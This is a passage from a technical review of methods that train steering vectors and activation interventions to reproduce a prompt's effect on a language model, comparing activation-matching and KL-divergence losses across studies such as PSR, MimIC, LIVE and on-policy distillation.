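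This is good evidence that the vector carries the preference, but not that it closely copies the prompt. Blank and colleagues used a strength of 3 for the Qwen test without the trait prompt. By the least-squares formula, this strength leaves the activation at the marker further from the teacher's, on average, than no steering would.

They also measured how well the vector predicts the teacher's number sequences. Without steering, the model's loss was 0.727 nats per token. Adding the vector at half strength in every layer, only at the marker, reduced the loss by 0.045, to 0.682. Putting the actual prompt in the context reduced it by 0.141, so the vector closed about 32% of the gap. Because the teacher wrote the sequences, the gap also estimates the forward KL, which the vector reduced from about 0.14 to 0.10 nats per token.

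Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to find out which prompts a vector can replace. Here they measured fit by the *steering rate*, which is how often the steered model named the target animal when asked for its favourite. Steering too hard can inflate this rate, because the model then names the animal whatever the question. So for Llama and OLMo, they limited the steering strength to keep the model from naming the animal 10% of the time or more on questions such as what its least favourite animal is.

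The steering rate predicted how strongly students acquired each preference, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had a steering rate of zero in Qwen, and students acquired none of those preferences. The peacock vector steered well, but students hadn't acquired the preference after the usual two passes through the data. After ten passes, they showed it at a rate close to the steering rate.

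Blank and colleagues conclude that a prompt does not produce subliminal learning if a difference of means approximates it poorly. They suggest that the model represents some animals too weakly for the vector to carry much meaning. In support, they found that students trained on text from a steered model learn its vector even when the vector is random, so a student can learn the vector without showing a preference. But a steering rate of zero could also mean that a vector that replaces the raccoon prompt exists and averaging at one token missed it. Training a vector to imitate that prompt could distinguish these explanations, but Blank and colleagues don't report trying it.

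## Matching the prompted model's activations

An average of prompt shifts is the best constant vector at one layer, but unlike a trained intervention, it cannot vary from token to token or account for what happens in later layers. To train an intervention, researchers choose its form, run the model with it switched on, measure how far the activations are from the prompted teacher's, and adjust the intervention's parameters by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Heyman and Vandeputte do this with a family of interventions they call *Prompt Steering Replacement* (PSR) models.

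### The loss, step by step

Each training step uses one triplet of plain prompt $x$, steered prompt $x'$ and response $y'$:

1. Run the teacher on $x'$ followed by $y'$, and record its activations $A_m(y'_i \mid x')$ at every response token $i$ and layer $m$.
2. Run the steered model on $x$ followed by the same $y'$, and record its activations $\tilde A_m(y'_i \mid x)$.
3. Compute the mean squared error between the two at each layer, and add up the layers.
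4. Update the intervention's parameters to reduce the total.

For an intervention at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the *activation-matching loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}} = \sum_{m=l}^{L} \frac{1}{nd} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert A_m(y'_i \mid x') - \tilde A_m(y'_i \mid x) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of response tokens and $d$ the number of coordinates in an activation. When Heyman and Vandeputte intervene at every layer, they start the sum at the first layer and train all the interventions together.

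The steered model writes nothing during training. It only reads the teacher's responses.

### Why the sum includes later layers

Heyman and Vandeputte include the later layers in case a simple intervention cannot reproduce the prompt shift at layer $l$. The extra terms penalize interventions that make the activations in those later layers harder to match.

The extra terms also change the solution. Suppose that an activation were a single number. The prompt raises it by 2 at layer 16 and, because the prompt goes on contributing, by 5 at each of the ten layers after that. An intervention at layer 16 adds $v$, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Fitting layer 16 alone gives $v = 2$, a perfect match there but 3 too little at every later layer. Fitting all eleven layers means minimising

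$$(v-2)^2 + 10(v-5)^2,$$

which gives $v = 52/11$, or about 4.7. The later layers are now almost right. At layer 16, however, the intervention moves the activation more than twice as far as the prompt does, and the relative RMSE is 1.36, worse than with no steering at all.

So a constant vector trained on this loss need not equal the average prompt shift. An intervention at a single layer overshoots at that layer because it also has to supply what the prompt would have added at later layers. Intervening at every layer avoids this overshoot, since in this example it could add 2 at layer 16 and the other 3 at layer 17.

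### A strength that depends on the token

PSR models use a token-dependent intervention. At each token, they change the activation $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b).$$

The direction $z$ is the same at every token, but its strength varies. The function $\lambda$ is a *probe*, a small model that computes a value from an activation, and here that value is the strength for the token. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if $w \cdot h + b$ is 2.5 at the end of a sentence, the intervention adds $2.5\alpha z$ there. If it is -1 in the middle of a word, ReLU turns it into zero and the intervention adds nothing.

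Training fits $z$, $w$ and $b$, which together have roughly 4,000 parameters per layer when each activation has about 2,000 coordinates. This is twice as many as a constant vector has. The all-layer PSR has a separate set of parameters for each layer. More parameters usually require more data, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that the all-layer PSR needed more examples than a difference of means to approach its full effect.

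During training, Heyman and Vandeputte set the global strength $\alpha$ to the judge's score for how strongly the response shows the trait, from 0 to 1, rather than training it. The probe then only has to learn which tokens to steer, because the score accounts for how flattering the whole response is. This assumes that a response with half the score came with roughly half the shift in activations. After training, the user sets $\alpha$.

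This intervention can exactly copy a prompt's shifts at one layer only if two assumptions hold. The first, which constant steering also makes, is that the shifts at all tokens lie along a single direction $z$, so that $\Delta_i = c_i z$ for some number $c_i$ at each token. The second is that $c_i$ can be computed from the token's activation before steering, which replaces constant steering's assumption that $c_i$ is the same at every token.

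Heyman and Vandeputte justify the second assumption by analogy with attention. The attention score between a response token and the instruction is a dot product between a linear function of the token's activation and a vector that represents the instruction. The probe also takes a dot product with the activation, so $w$ could serve as that vector. The analogy is loose, because a real attention weight also depends on the other tokens, and the accumulated shift comes from many heads in many layers.

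Some direct evidence also comes from two sycophantic responses from Llama-3.2-3B, on which the PSR models steered strongly at about the same tokens as the prompt did. This was true even of a version trained with the likelihood loss, which neither uses the teacher's activations nor rewards copying the prompt's pattern, so the probe must have found useful information about that pattern in the activations it reads. Two responses is a small sample, but Heyman and Vandeputte also found that the tokens with the strongest shifts are fairly consistent across layers, except in layers where the prompt has almost no effect.

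The single-direction assumption has less support. It is based on earlier work that found directions in activation space that control behaviour. That work shows that changing activations along one direction can be enough to steer a model, but a prompt may change them along several.

Zhu and Zhu's mathematical analysis suggests why long prompts are hard to copy with one vector. They start with a vector that matches a prompt's effect on an attention head, and work out how much the query (the vector a later token uses to read from the context) can change before the match fails. For a one-token prompt, the query can change freely in all but one or two dimensions. Each additional prompt token or steered token can rule out another dimension, and in OLMo 3 7B the query's freedom did shrink as they added either kind. So the longer the instruction, the narrower the range of later tokens for which a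 single vector should reproduce its effect. Their vector has a fixed strength, though, and they did not test whether varying the strength by token would help.

### Keeping the probe from going silent

A ReLU probe can fail in a way that a constant vector cannot. If $w \cdot h + b$ is negative at every token, the strength is zero everywhere. The gradient is zero as well, so gradient descent has no way to recover. Heyman and Vandeputte guard against this with a penalty,

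$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_i \lambda(h_i)\Big),$$

which applies whenever the strengths across a response add up to less than 1.

The penalty can keep a probe from ending up at zero on every input, but it can't recover one that already outputs zero on all the training data, because the penalty's gradient passes through the same ReLU and so is zero too. It also doesn't guarantee any steering. Halving $z$ and doubling $\lambda$ leaves the intervention unchanged, so the sum of strengths can be large even when the effect is negligible.

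Heyman and Vandeputte turned the penalty off on AxBench after it hurt performance in tuning experiments, particularly for models trained to match activations. They don't explain why the penalty had this effect.

### How close the activations get

Heyman and Vandeputte measured relative RMSE on responses to the evaluation questions. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer PSR trained on the activation-matching loss came closest to the prompted teacher. From about layer 10 on, its error was well below the error between equivalent wordings of the prompt. Trends were similar for other models and traits.

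That is a close match for such a simple intervention, but the comparison with equivalent wordings favours it. All five wordings appear in the training data, and only hints in the text indicate to the steered model which one produced a given response. It therefore learns something like their average. Suppose that the five instructions' shifts scatter independently around a common centre, each at an average squared distance $s$. Two of them are then $2s$ apart on average, while the average of all five is only $0.8s$ from any one of them. An intervention that only reproduced the average would have a relative RMSE about 37% lower than that of another wording. Copying the average may be what a user wants, since the exact wording seldom matters. But beating this baseline is easier than matching one particular prompt more closely than a paraphrase does.

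Constant vectors at every layer, trained on the same loss, also reached low errors, which is surprising given how uneven the prompt's shifts are across tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the steering to the right tokens. They found that with a constant vector at layer 16, the pattern of changes across tokens had begun to resemble the prompt's by layer 26. The vector alone can't explain this, since the residual stream would carry the same shift forward at every token.

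Methods that steer a single layer did much worse at that layer, where their error jumped above 1 before falling below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte interpret this as the model partly returning from an unnatural state to its usual behaviour. Another possible cause, suggested by the one-number example, is that an intervention fitted to later layers overshoots at the layer where it is applied.

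The way the errors are averaged may further raise the reported error of constant vectors. The formula for relative RMSE gives one ratio per token, and if Heyman and Vandeputte average those ratios, tokens with tiny shifts have a large effect on the result. For example, suppose two tokens have shifts of 10 and 1 in the same direction, and the average, 5.5, is added to both. The ratios are 0.45 and 4.5, with a mean of about 2.5. Pooling the squared errors and the squared shifts before dividing gives a relative RMSE of 0.63.

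A close match in activations doesn't show how the prompt works at each layer, either. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the all-layer PSR and the all-layer constant intervention learned steering vectors with low cosine similarity, even at layers where both closely matched the teacher. Vectors from single-layer training were nearly perpendicular to those from all-layer training. Joint training shapes each vector by its effect on all later layers, so the vector need not resemble the prompt's own contribution at that layer. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying a particular layer by replacing the prompt's effect there and leaving the prompt in place everywhere else.

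### Imitating worked examples

A prompt can also steer a model with worked examples instead of an instruction. In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) train an intervention to replace such examples in models that take both images and text. Examples make these models' prompts long, because each image may take up thousands of tokens. Their method, MimIC, starts from an exact formula for the effect of examples on a single attention head.

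A head compares the current token's query $q$ with a *key* for each token in the context, and the result determines how much of that token's *value* it adds to its output. Let $K_D$ and $V_D$ be the keys and values of the example tokens, and $K$ and $V$ those of the remaining tokens. If $\mathrm{SA}$ is the output of the head, then

$$\mathrm{SA}\big(q, [K_D; K], [V_D; V]\big) = \mathrm{SA}(q, K, V) + \mu\,\big(\mathrm{SA}(q, K_D, V_D) - \mathrm{SA}(q, K, V)\big),$$

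$$\mu = \frac{Z_1}{Z_1 + Z_2}.$$

Here $Z_1$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores over the example tokens, and $Z_2$ is the same sum over the remaining tokens, so $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the examples. The first term on the right is the head's output without the examples, and the second is the shift they cause.

The same algebra applies to a steering instruction, so it bears on both PSR assumptions. The strength $\mu$ depends on the token's query, as the second assumption requires, but also on the rest of the context through $Z_2$. The bracketed term depends on the query too, so the direction of the shift generally changes from token to token, even within one head, and a single direction can only approximate it.

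Jiang and colleagues make that approximation separately for each head. They replace the bracket with a learned vector $v$ and estimate $\log Z_1$ with a learned linear function $f(q)$. The head's output becomes

$$\mathrm{SA}(q, K, V) + \frac{e^{f(q)}}{e^{f(q)} + Z_2}\, v.$$

MimIC adds its shift inside each attention head, before the model combines the heads and passes the result to the feed-forward network. PSR models change the residual stream instead. The strength of MimIC's shift also lies between 0 and 1. Like the influence of real examples, it falls for a given query as the rest of the context draws more attention.

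At each training step, Jiang and colleagues draw random examples and one further question from a pool of 1,000. They use 32 examples for the model Idefics-9b and eight for Idefics2-8b. The original model reads the examples and the question, while the steered model reads only the question. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{j} \lVert h_{m,j} - h'_{m,j} \rVert^2 \;+\; 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gt}},$$

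where $h_{m,j}$ and $h'_{m,j}$ are the activations of the steered and original models at layer $m$ and question token $j$, and $N$ is the number of layers. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gt}}$, is the negative log-probability of the correct answer from the dataset. MimIC therefore combines imitation with ordinary supervised training.

On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about images, Idefics-9b answered 29.3% correctly without examples, 56.2% with 32 examples and 59.6% with MimIC. A perfect copy of the teacher, the model with examples, would have scored the same as the teacher. MimIC scored 3.4 points higher, so it must have departed from the teacher, most likely because it was trained on correct answers. MimIC also roughly matched the 32-example score when Jiang and colleagues trained it to imitate a much weaker teacher, a model with only one example.

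Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of the activation-matching term by replacing it with a KL divergence. They measured the distance between each model's activations and those of Idefics-9b prompted with 32 examples, at the first answer token and averaged over layers. They also trained LoRA, which adds low-rank changes to the model's weights, with and without the term.

| Distance from the model with 32 examples | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
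|---|---|---|
| No examples, no training | 42.97 | 41.21 |
| MimIC with activation matching | 30.17 | 28.25 |
| MimIC with KL instead | 32.13 | 29.76 |
| LoRA with activation matching | 31.89 | 30.18 |
| LoRA without it | 61.18 | 47.18 |

Activation matching brought MimIC only slightly closer to its target than KL did, and about 70% of the original distance remained. The matching term made a much bigger difference to LoRA. Without it, training on correct answers pushed the activations further from the target than they had been before training. Yet LoRA trained that way scored 55.6% on VQAv2, within a point of the model prompted with examples. Behaviour was similar even though the activations were very different, and only the training objective had changed in this comparison.

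Jiang and colleagues report only distances for these variants of the loss, not accuracy. Their ablations therefore show that activation matching makes the activations more similar, but not that it improves the answers.

They did measure accuracy when they changed where they compared activations. Training converged faster when they matched activations straight after attention rather than after the feed-forward network, but accuracy was lower, especially with little training data. They suspect that the feed-forward network amplifies small errors in the attention output. If so, this supports Heyman and Vandeputte's decision to score an intervention on its downstream effects.

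Varying the strength improved accuracy less than the uneven shifts might suggest. When Jiang and colleagues gave each head a fixed learned strength, accuracy on VQAv2 fell by 1.7 points to 57.95%, still above the score with 32 examples.

With 8,000 training samples, LoRA overtook MimIC on both question-answering benchmarks in Idefics2-8b. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the imitation objective, which limits the student to its teacher's performance. But MimIC has about 1/68 as many parameters as LoRA in that model, so its small size could explain the result just as well.

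### Where squared error misleads

Squared error penalises differences that have no effect on the output, as in the earlier two-token example, and summing it over layers can make this worse. If an error lies in a direction that later layers neither use nor overwrite, the residual stream carries it forward and it adds to the loss again at each one. A harmless error at the first of eleven layers then adds eleven times as much to the loss as the same error at the last. Neither Heyman and Vandeputte nor Jiang and colleagues measure how much of their remaining error is harmless, so we can't tell from their results how much capacity is wasted on reducing such error. Weighting each direction by its effect on the next-token probabilities would avoid the problem.

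The sum also gives more weight to layers with larger shifts. A 10% error in a shift of length 20 adds as much to the loss as missing a shift of length 2 altogether. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompt shifts grow in absolute size towards the later layers, so the loss mostly reflects how well those layers match. MimIC's loss averages over layers without rescaling them, so it has the same bias.

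This may be an advantage for copying outputs, because the last layers are nearest to the output, but it is a drawback for copying the prompt's internal workings. It might help explain why the all-layer PSR beat equivalent wordings only from about layer 10, although early shifts could also be harder to predict. Dividing each layer's error by the size of its prompt shift would be an easy way to check, but Heyman and Vandeputte report no such experiment.

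Matching activations fails most clearly on IFEval's format instructions, where the loss barely fell for several instruction types. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer cannot capture the prompt's effect in those cases. Instructions that need an argument don't fully explain the failure, because when they left those out, training the single-layer PSR on likelihood still worked better than training it on activations in all four models.

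Format instructions plausibly need more than one direction because they require different effects at different points in a response. An instruction to put the answer in quotation marks must produce an opening mark at the start and a closing mark at the end, with little effect in between. A probe can strengthen or weaken the effect of a single direction, but it cannot make a direction that favours opening a quotation favour closing it instead. Flattery is simpler because it favours similar wording throughout.

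Heyman and Vandeputte propose interventions with several directions as future work. Each direction could have its own probe, as in

$$h + \alpha \sum_k \lambda_k(h)\, z_k.$$

However, extra flexibility can reduce accuracy when data is scarce. Jiang and colleagues replaced the attention over the examples with a learned linear function instead of a fixed vector, so that the direction could vary with the query. Accuracy on VQAv2 was 47.7% with the linear function and 58.8% with the fixed vector. They suggest that the linear function was more sensitive to the random choice of examples at each step.

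## Matching the prompted model's next-token distribution

Activation matching penalises every difference between the steered model's activations and the prompted model's, including differences that don't affect the output. Researchers who only need the outputs to agree can compare the next-token distributions instead, without constraining the activations.

### One training step

The training data can be the same triplets of plain prompt $x$, steered prompt $x'$ and response $y'$. Writing $y'_{<i}$ for the response up to token $i$, the *KL loss* is

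$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y'_{<i})\big).$$

As in activation matching, each step takes two forward passes, one by the teacher on $x'$ and one by the steered model on $x$, with the same response $y'$ appended to both inputs. But the loss here compares the two next-token distributions at each response token and sums the results. The gradient flows from the steered model's logits back through the frozen layers to the intervention.

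Because the gradient for each logit is the steered model's probability minus the teacher's, a single step adjusts every word in the vocabulary.

Some papers, including *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), divide the sum of the per-token KL divergences by the length of the response, so a 20-token reply counts as much as a 200-token one. Only the undivided sum, averaged over the teacher's responses, equals the forward KL between whole responses.

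For small errors, the KL loss is a weighted squared error. If $\delta_u$ is the error in the logit of token $u$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{u \sim p_T}(\delta_u),$$

which is half the variance of the logit errors under the teacher's distribution. A small error on a token with probability 0.1 therefore costs about 90 times as much as the same error on a token with probability 0.001. Activation matching lacks this weighting.

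The teacher's distributions on a fixed text never change, so researchers could compute them once and store them. But 1,000 responses of 200 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would require storing ten billion numbers, so running the teacher again at each step may take fewer resources.

### The link to the likelihood loss

The likelihood loss needs only the text of the response, without the teacher's probabilities:

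$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{lik}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_S(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i}).$$

The two losses are closely related. Take one point in a response, and let $P$ be the teacher's next-token distribution there and $Q$ the steered model's. If the teacher samples the next token from $P$, the expected likelihood loss at that point is

$$-\sum_u P(u)\log Q(u) = \sum_u P(u)\log\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)} - \sum_u P(u)\log P(u) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + H(P),$$

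where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. Adding up the tokens and averaging over the teacher's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{lik}}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}] + H_T,$$

where $H_T$ is the entropy of the teacher's whole response. Training cannot change $H_T$, so both losses have the same expected gradient and the same best intervention, although sampled tokens make the likelihood loss noisier. In the two-token example, the teacher's entropy of 0.387 and the best forward KL of 0.050 add up to a likelihood loss of 0.437 nats per token. Even a perfect copy would have a likelihood loss of 0.387, so the loss alone doesn't show how close a copy is.

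This relationship holds only if the text consists of unfiltered, ordinary samples from the teacher. If another model generated the responses, as in AxBench, the same algebra applies with that model's distribution in place of $P$, so the likelihood loss trains the steered model to match that other model. The KL loss would still train it to match the prompted teacher on such text, but in contexts that the teacher might seldom produce.

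Filtering the teacher's replies also affects the two losses differently. Suppose the prompted teacher flatters in 80% of its replies, a filter discards the rest, and the first word determines whether a reply flatters. The likelihood loss then trains the steered model to flatter every time. The KL loss still trains it to begin a flattering reply 80% of the time, because the filter doesn't change the teacher's distribution for the first word. The likelihood loss therefore suits researchers who filter to outperform the prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte do, while the KL loss partly undoes their filtering.

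Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, has a similar effect. If the teacher gives "Brilliant" a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding picks it every time, and the likelihood loss pushes its probability towards 1. The KL loss keeps the target at 0.6, but training covers only the contexts that occur in greedy text. Sampling at a low temperature, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities, has a milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, a word with probability 0.6 competing with one other word appears 69% of the time.

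### What each direction favours

The two directions lead to different mistakes because one tends to be mode-covering and the other mode-seeking. In this made-up example, the teacher has two good opening words and almost never uses a third, nonsensical one. The intervention can produce only copy A or copy B.

| | "Brilliant" | "Absolutely" | "Banana" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
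| Teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | | |
| Copy A | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Copy B | 0.979 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 1.27 | 0.59 |

Forward KL is lower for copy A, which keeps both good openings but produces nonsense one time in five. Reverse KL is lower for copy B, whose output is as sensible as the teacher's but nearly always opens the same way. Training a weak intervention on forward KL may therefore make the output less fluent, while training it on reverse KL may make the output less varied. The likelihood loss has the same bias as forward KL because the two have the same optimum.

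*SteerDistill* (2026) uses both directions of KL divergence to train agents built on language models with reduced-precision weights. At turns where a steering prompt has corrected the agent's behaviour, the method minimises forward KL from a frozen copy of the model with that prompt to the learner without it. At all other turns, it minimises reverse KL to the full-precision model. The method trains weights rather than activations, but its forward term has the same form as the KL loss above.

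### LIVE and the 32 demonstrations

Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, used the KL loss to replace worked examples in Idefics-9b, the image-and-text model on which Jiang and colleagues later tested MimIC. They add a vector $\alpha_l v_l$ to the output of each layer $l$ and train both the vector and its weight, for a total of 131,104 parameters. For each of 8,000 training questions $\hat{x}$, they draw 32 other question-answer pairs at random as demonstrations $X_D$. The loss is

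$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{x} \mid X_D) \,\|\, p(\hat{x} \mid V, \alpha)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gt}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gt}} = -\sum_i \log p(\hat{x}_i \mid V, \alpha),$$

where $V$ and $\alpha$ are the sets of vectors and weights. The second term rewards the correct answers in the dataset, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Peng and colleagues also trained with each term alone.

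| Accuracy (%) | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.25 | 30.54 |
| 32 demonstrations (the teacher) | 56.18 | 48.48 |
| Vectors trained on KL only | 54.76 | 46.94 |
| Vectors trained on correct answers only | 41.64 | 43.96 |
| Vectors trained on both | 58.54 | 50.08 |

Vectors trained with KL alone recovered 95% of the demonstrations' benefit on VQAv2 and 91% on OK-VQA, slightly below the teacher. They beat the teacher only when the loss also included correct answers.

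Training on correct answers alone, a likelihood loss on text that the teacher didn't write, did much worse than imitating the teacher. This is surprising because the teacher is wrong almost half the time. Peng and colleagues conclude that with so few parameters, the KL term captures the task more robustly. A full distribution also carries more information than one answer, but their ablation doesn't separate that advantage from others, such as the teacher's behaviour being easier for a vector to reproduce.

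If training draws new demonstrations each time, the average forward KL for any one question is smallest when the steered model's distribution equals the mean of the teacher's distributions. (Reverse KL would give a normalised geometric mean, which suppresses any word that even a few draws make very unlikely.) Training towards the mean blurs out the peculiarities of particular demonstrations. When Peng and colleagues chose demonstrations with images similar to the question's, accuracy on VQAv2 fell slightly, to 57.68%. They suspect the vectors learned details of the similar examples as well as the task.

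The form of the intervention mattered at least as much as the loss. Sharing one vector across all layers cut accuracy to 37.94% on VQAv2 and 41.07% on OK-VQA. Peng and colleagues also added the KL term to LoRA training, with LoRA applied only to the model's output head, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 and 2.8 points.

Although the loss never compares activations, the trained vectors moved them in roughly the teacher's direction. At the first answer token, the cosine similarity between the shift from the vectors and the shift from 32 demonstrations was 0.742 on VQAv2 and 0.829 on OK-VQA. Even if the vectors' shift were scaled to the best length, similarities like these would leave roughly 45% and 31% of the squared error that remains with no shift at all. The outputs were much closer to the teacher's than the activations were, at least as measured by accuracy.

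### KL as a criterion for task vectors

The vectors that Kwon and colleagues judge by forward KL are *task vectors*, which replace worked examples and which researchers usually extract without training. Their criterion, for a set of demonstrations $Z$ and an extraction method $f$, is

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z) \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z))\big)\Big],$$

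where $P_{\mathrm{icl}}$ comes from the model with demonstrations and $P_{\mathrm{tv}}$ from the model with the task vector. Computing it does not require correct answers for the test questions.

The criterion was tested on four existing extraction methods, four text classification benchmarks and two models, with 20 random sets of 30 demonstrations each. Within each method, lower KL divergence correlated with higher accuracy, with most correlations above 0.6 in magnitude.

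Matching the teacher improves accuracy only if the teacher is accurate. In a later experiment, Kwon and colleagues transferred task vectors from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%. But on TREC, a question classification benchmark, the larger model did worse with demonstrations than the smaller one, and the transfer lowered accuracy by 13 points.

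Another weakness of the criterion is that it uses only the probabilities of the label words, rescaled to sum to 1. A vector could put 99% of the probability on irrelevant words and still get a perfect score. That may be acceptable for classification, where the program can ignore other words, but not for open-ended text.

Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to lower this KL, the *Linear Task Vector* (LTV). They don't minimise the KL itself, because that would require iterative training. They use their bound on KL in terms of squared error in the last-layer activation, and minimise the squared error instead. The vector added to an activation $h$ is $Wh$, where the matrix $W$ solves

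$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - WH \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of $H$ are last-layer activations for 256 unlabelled questions, computed without demonstrations, and the columns of $Y$ are the shifts that the demonstrations cause. The second term discourages large entries in $W$. The equation has an exact solution, so LTV needs no gradient descent.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% without demonstrations and 82.7% with them. LTV scored 75.5%, compared with 70.8% for the best earlier method. For Llama-2-13B, LTV came closer to the 83.0% that the model achieved with demonstrations, scoring 79.5%. Kwon and colleagues also varied the form of the map from activation to shift on Llama-3.1-8B:

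| Added to the last-layer activation | Accuracy (%) | KL from the model with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every question | 55.7 | 0.694 |
| A linear function of the activation | 75.2 | 0.147 |
| A two-layer network applied to the activation | 77.7 | 0.132 |

The constant vector here is the average shift, which minimizes squared error among constant vectors, but it did worse than no steering. At the last layer, a constant vector adds a fixed amount to each label's logit, the same for every question, because no later layers can make its effect depend on the question. Training the vector directly on the KL could at least have avoided increasing the KL on the training questions, since the vector can always be zero. Kwon and colleagues don't report that experiment.

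The linear map succeeded, but it has far more parameters than a steering vector. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, $W$ has nearly 17 million entries, while a steering vector has 4,096.

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL loss with no prompt. The target interpolates between the log-probabilities of several LoRA-adapted models, and the loss trains matrices for merging those models. Each adaptation's steering vector is the average rate at which the merged model's activations change as that adaptation grows stronger.

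### Teacher text and the steered model's own text

The objectives described so far train the steered model on text that the teacher or a dataset supplies. As *Instruct, Not Answer* points out, this leaves the model untrained on partial responses that it produces but its teacher rarely does. Suppose the teacher always opens with praise, but the steered model opens neutrally one time in ten. The training data contain no neutral openings, so they don't show how the prompted teacher would add praise after one.

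*On-policy* training addresses this by sampling responses from the steered model as it learns. The steered model answers the plain prompt, and the frozen model, with the steering prompt in its context, computes a next-token distribution at each point in that answer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) classes this arrangement as self-distillation, because the teacher is the student's own model with extra information. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the loss for training weights, which in this notation is

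$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

This is reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy training. The direction of the KL and the source of the text are separate choices, so training can also use forward KL on the student's text.

Each token the steered model samples becomes part of the context for its later predictions, so an exact gradient would have to account for how changing the model changes the sampled text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) follows the common practice of treating that text as fixed. The gradient then moves the steered model's next-token distribution closer to the prompted model's in each sampled context, but it doesn't lower the probability of an early token just because that token leads to text where the two models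 disagree.

On-policy training is slow. Generating a 200-token response takes 200 sequential steps, whereas processing a finished one takes a single parallel pass. The steered model also has to generate new responses as it changes, so stored teacher distributions soon go out of date.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* saves computation by including only the student's most probable tokens in the KL. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) does the same with 16 tokens. This could be a problem for steering, because the purpose of a prompt may be to elicit words that are unlikely without it. For example, if "Brilliant" isn't among the student's 16 most probable opening tokens, the loss doesn't directly raise its probability.

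There is evidence that training on a model's own text can be worth the extra computation when the weights are being changed. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to match a teacher with extra context, including optimised system prompts. They report that the models were more accurate than those trained with baseline methods and better preserved abilities outside the training tasks.

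As of October 2026, no published study appears to train a steering vector this way against a prompted teacher. Two recent studies train activation interventions on the student's own text, but with other teachers.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and used them as teachers for the original models. They trained one constant vector per layer, with the weights frozen. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training on the teacher's text instead recovered a similar share and produced vectors that pointed in broadly similar directions. Performance dropped sharply with teachers that had not come from reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed as the gap between teacher and student widened. A prompted teacher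 has the same weights as its student, but a strong prompt can still change the next-token distribution a great deal, so it isn't clear which of these results would carry over to prompted teachers.

Constant vectors also worked poorly near the output, as in the last-layer experiment of Kwon and colleagues. Cai and colleagues replaced them at four late layers with a single direction whose strength depended on the token, which lowered the KL and improved performance at all four. A control with the same number of parameters but a fixed strength did not reproduce the improvement. These results support token-dependent interventions under a KL loss too, at least in late layers.

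In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own attempts at mathematics problems that it solved at most 75% of the time, with larger Qwen models as teachers. They tried full fine-tuning and several interventions that left the weights frozen. In one of these, a small encoder computed an offset from each problem and added it to the embeddings of the prompt tokens. Training this intervention on forward KL lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points. The KL kept falling during training, but no configuration produced a reliable improvement.

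Yang and colleagues think this happens because the teacher also has to continue from the student's mistakes. Once a solution contains a wrong step, matching the teacher's next token may only teach the student to continue the wrong solution more convincingly. The size of the effect is uncertain, since most comparisons used the same 30 test problems, and repeated runs of the untrained model gave different results on ten of them.

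A prompted teacher should be better able to correct a reply that doesn't follow the instruction, because the instruction is still in its context. This doesn't help if strong steering has made the reply incoherent. The teacher's most probable continuation may then be further incoherent text, and a steered model that learned to produce it would still reduce its KL loss.

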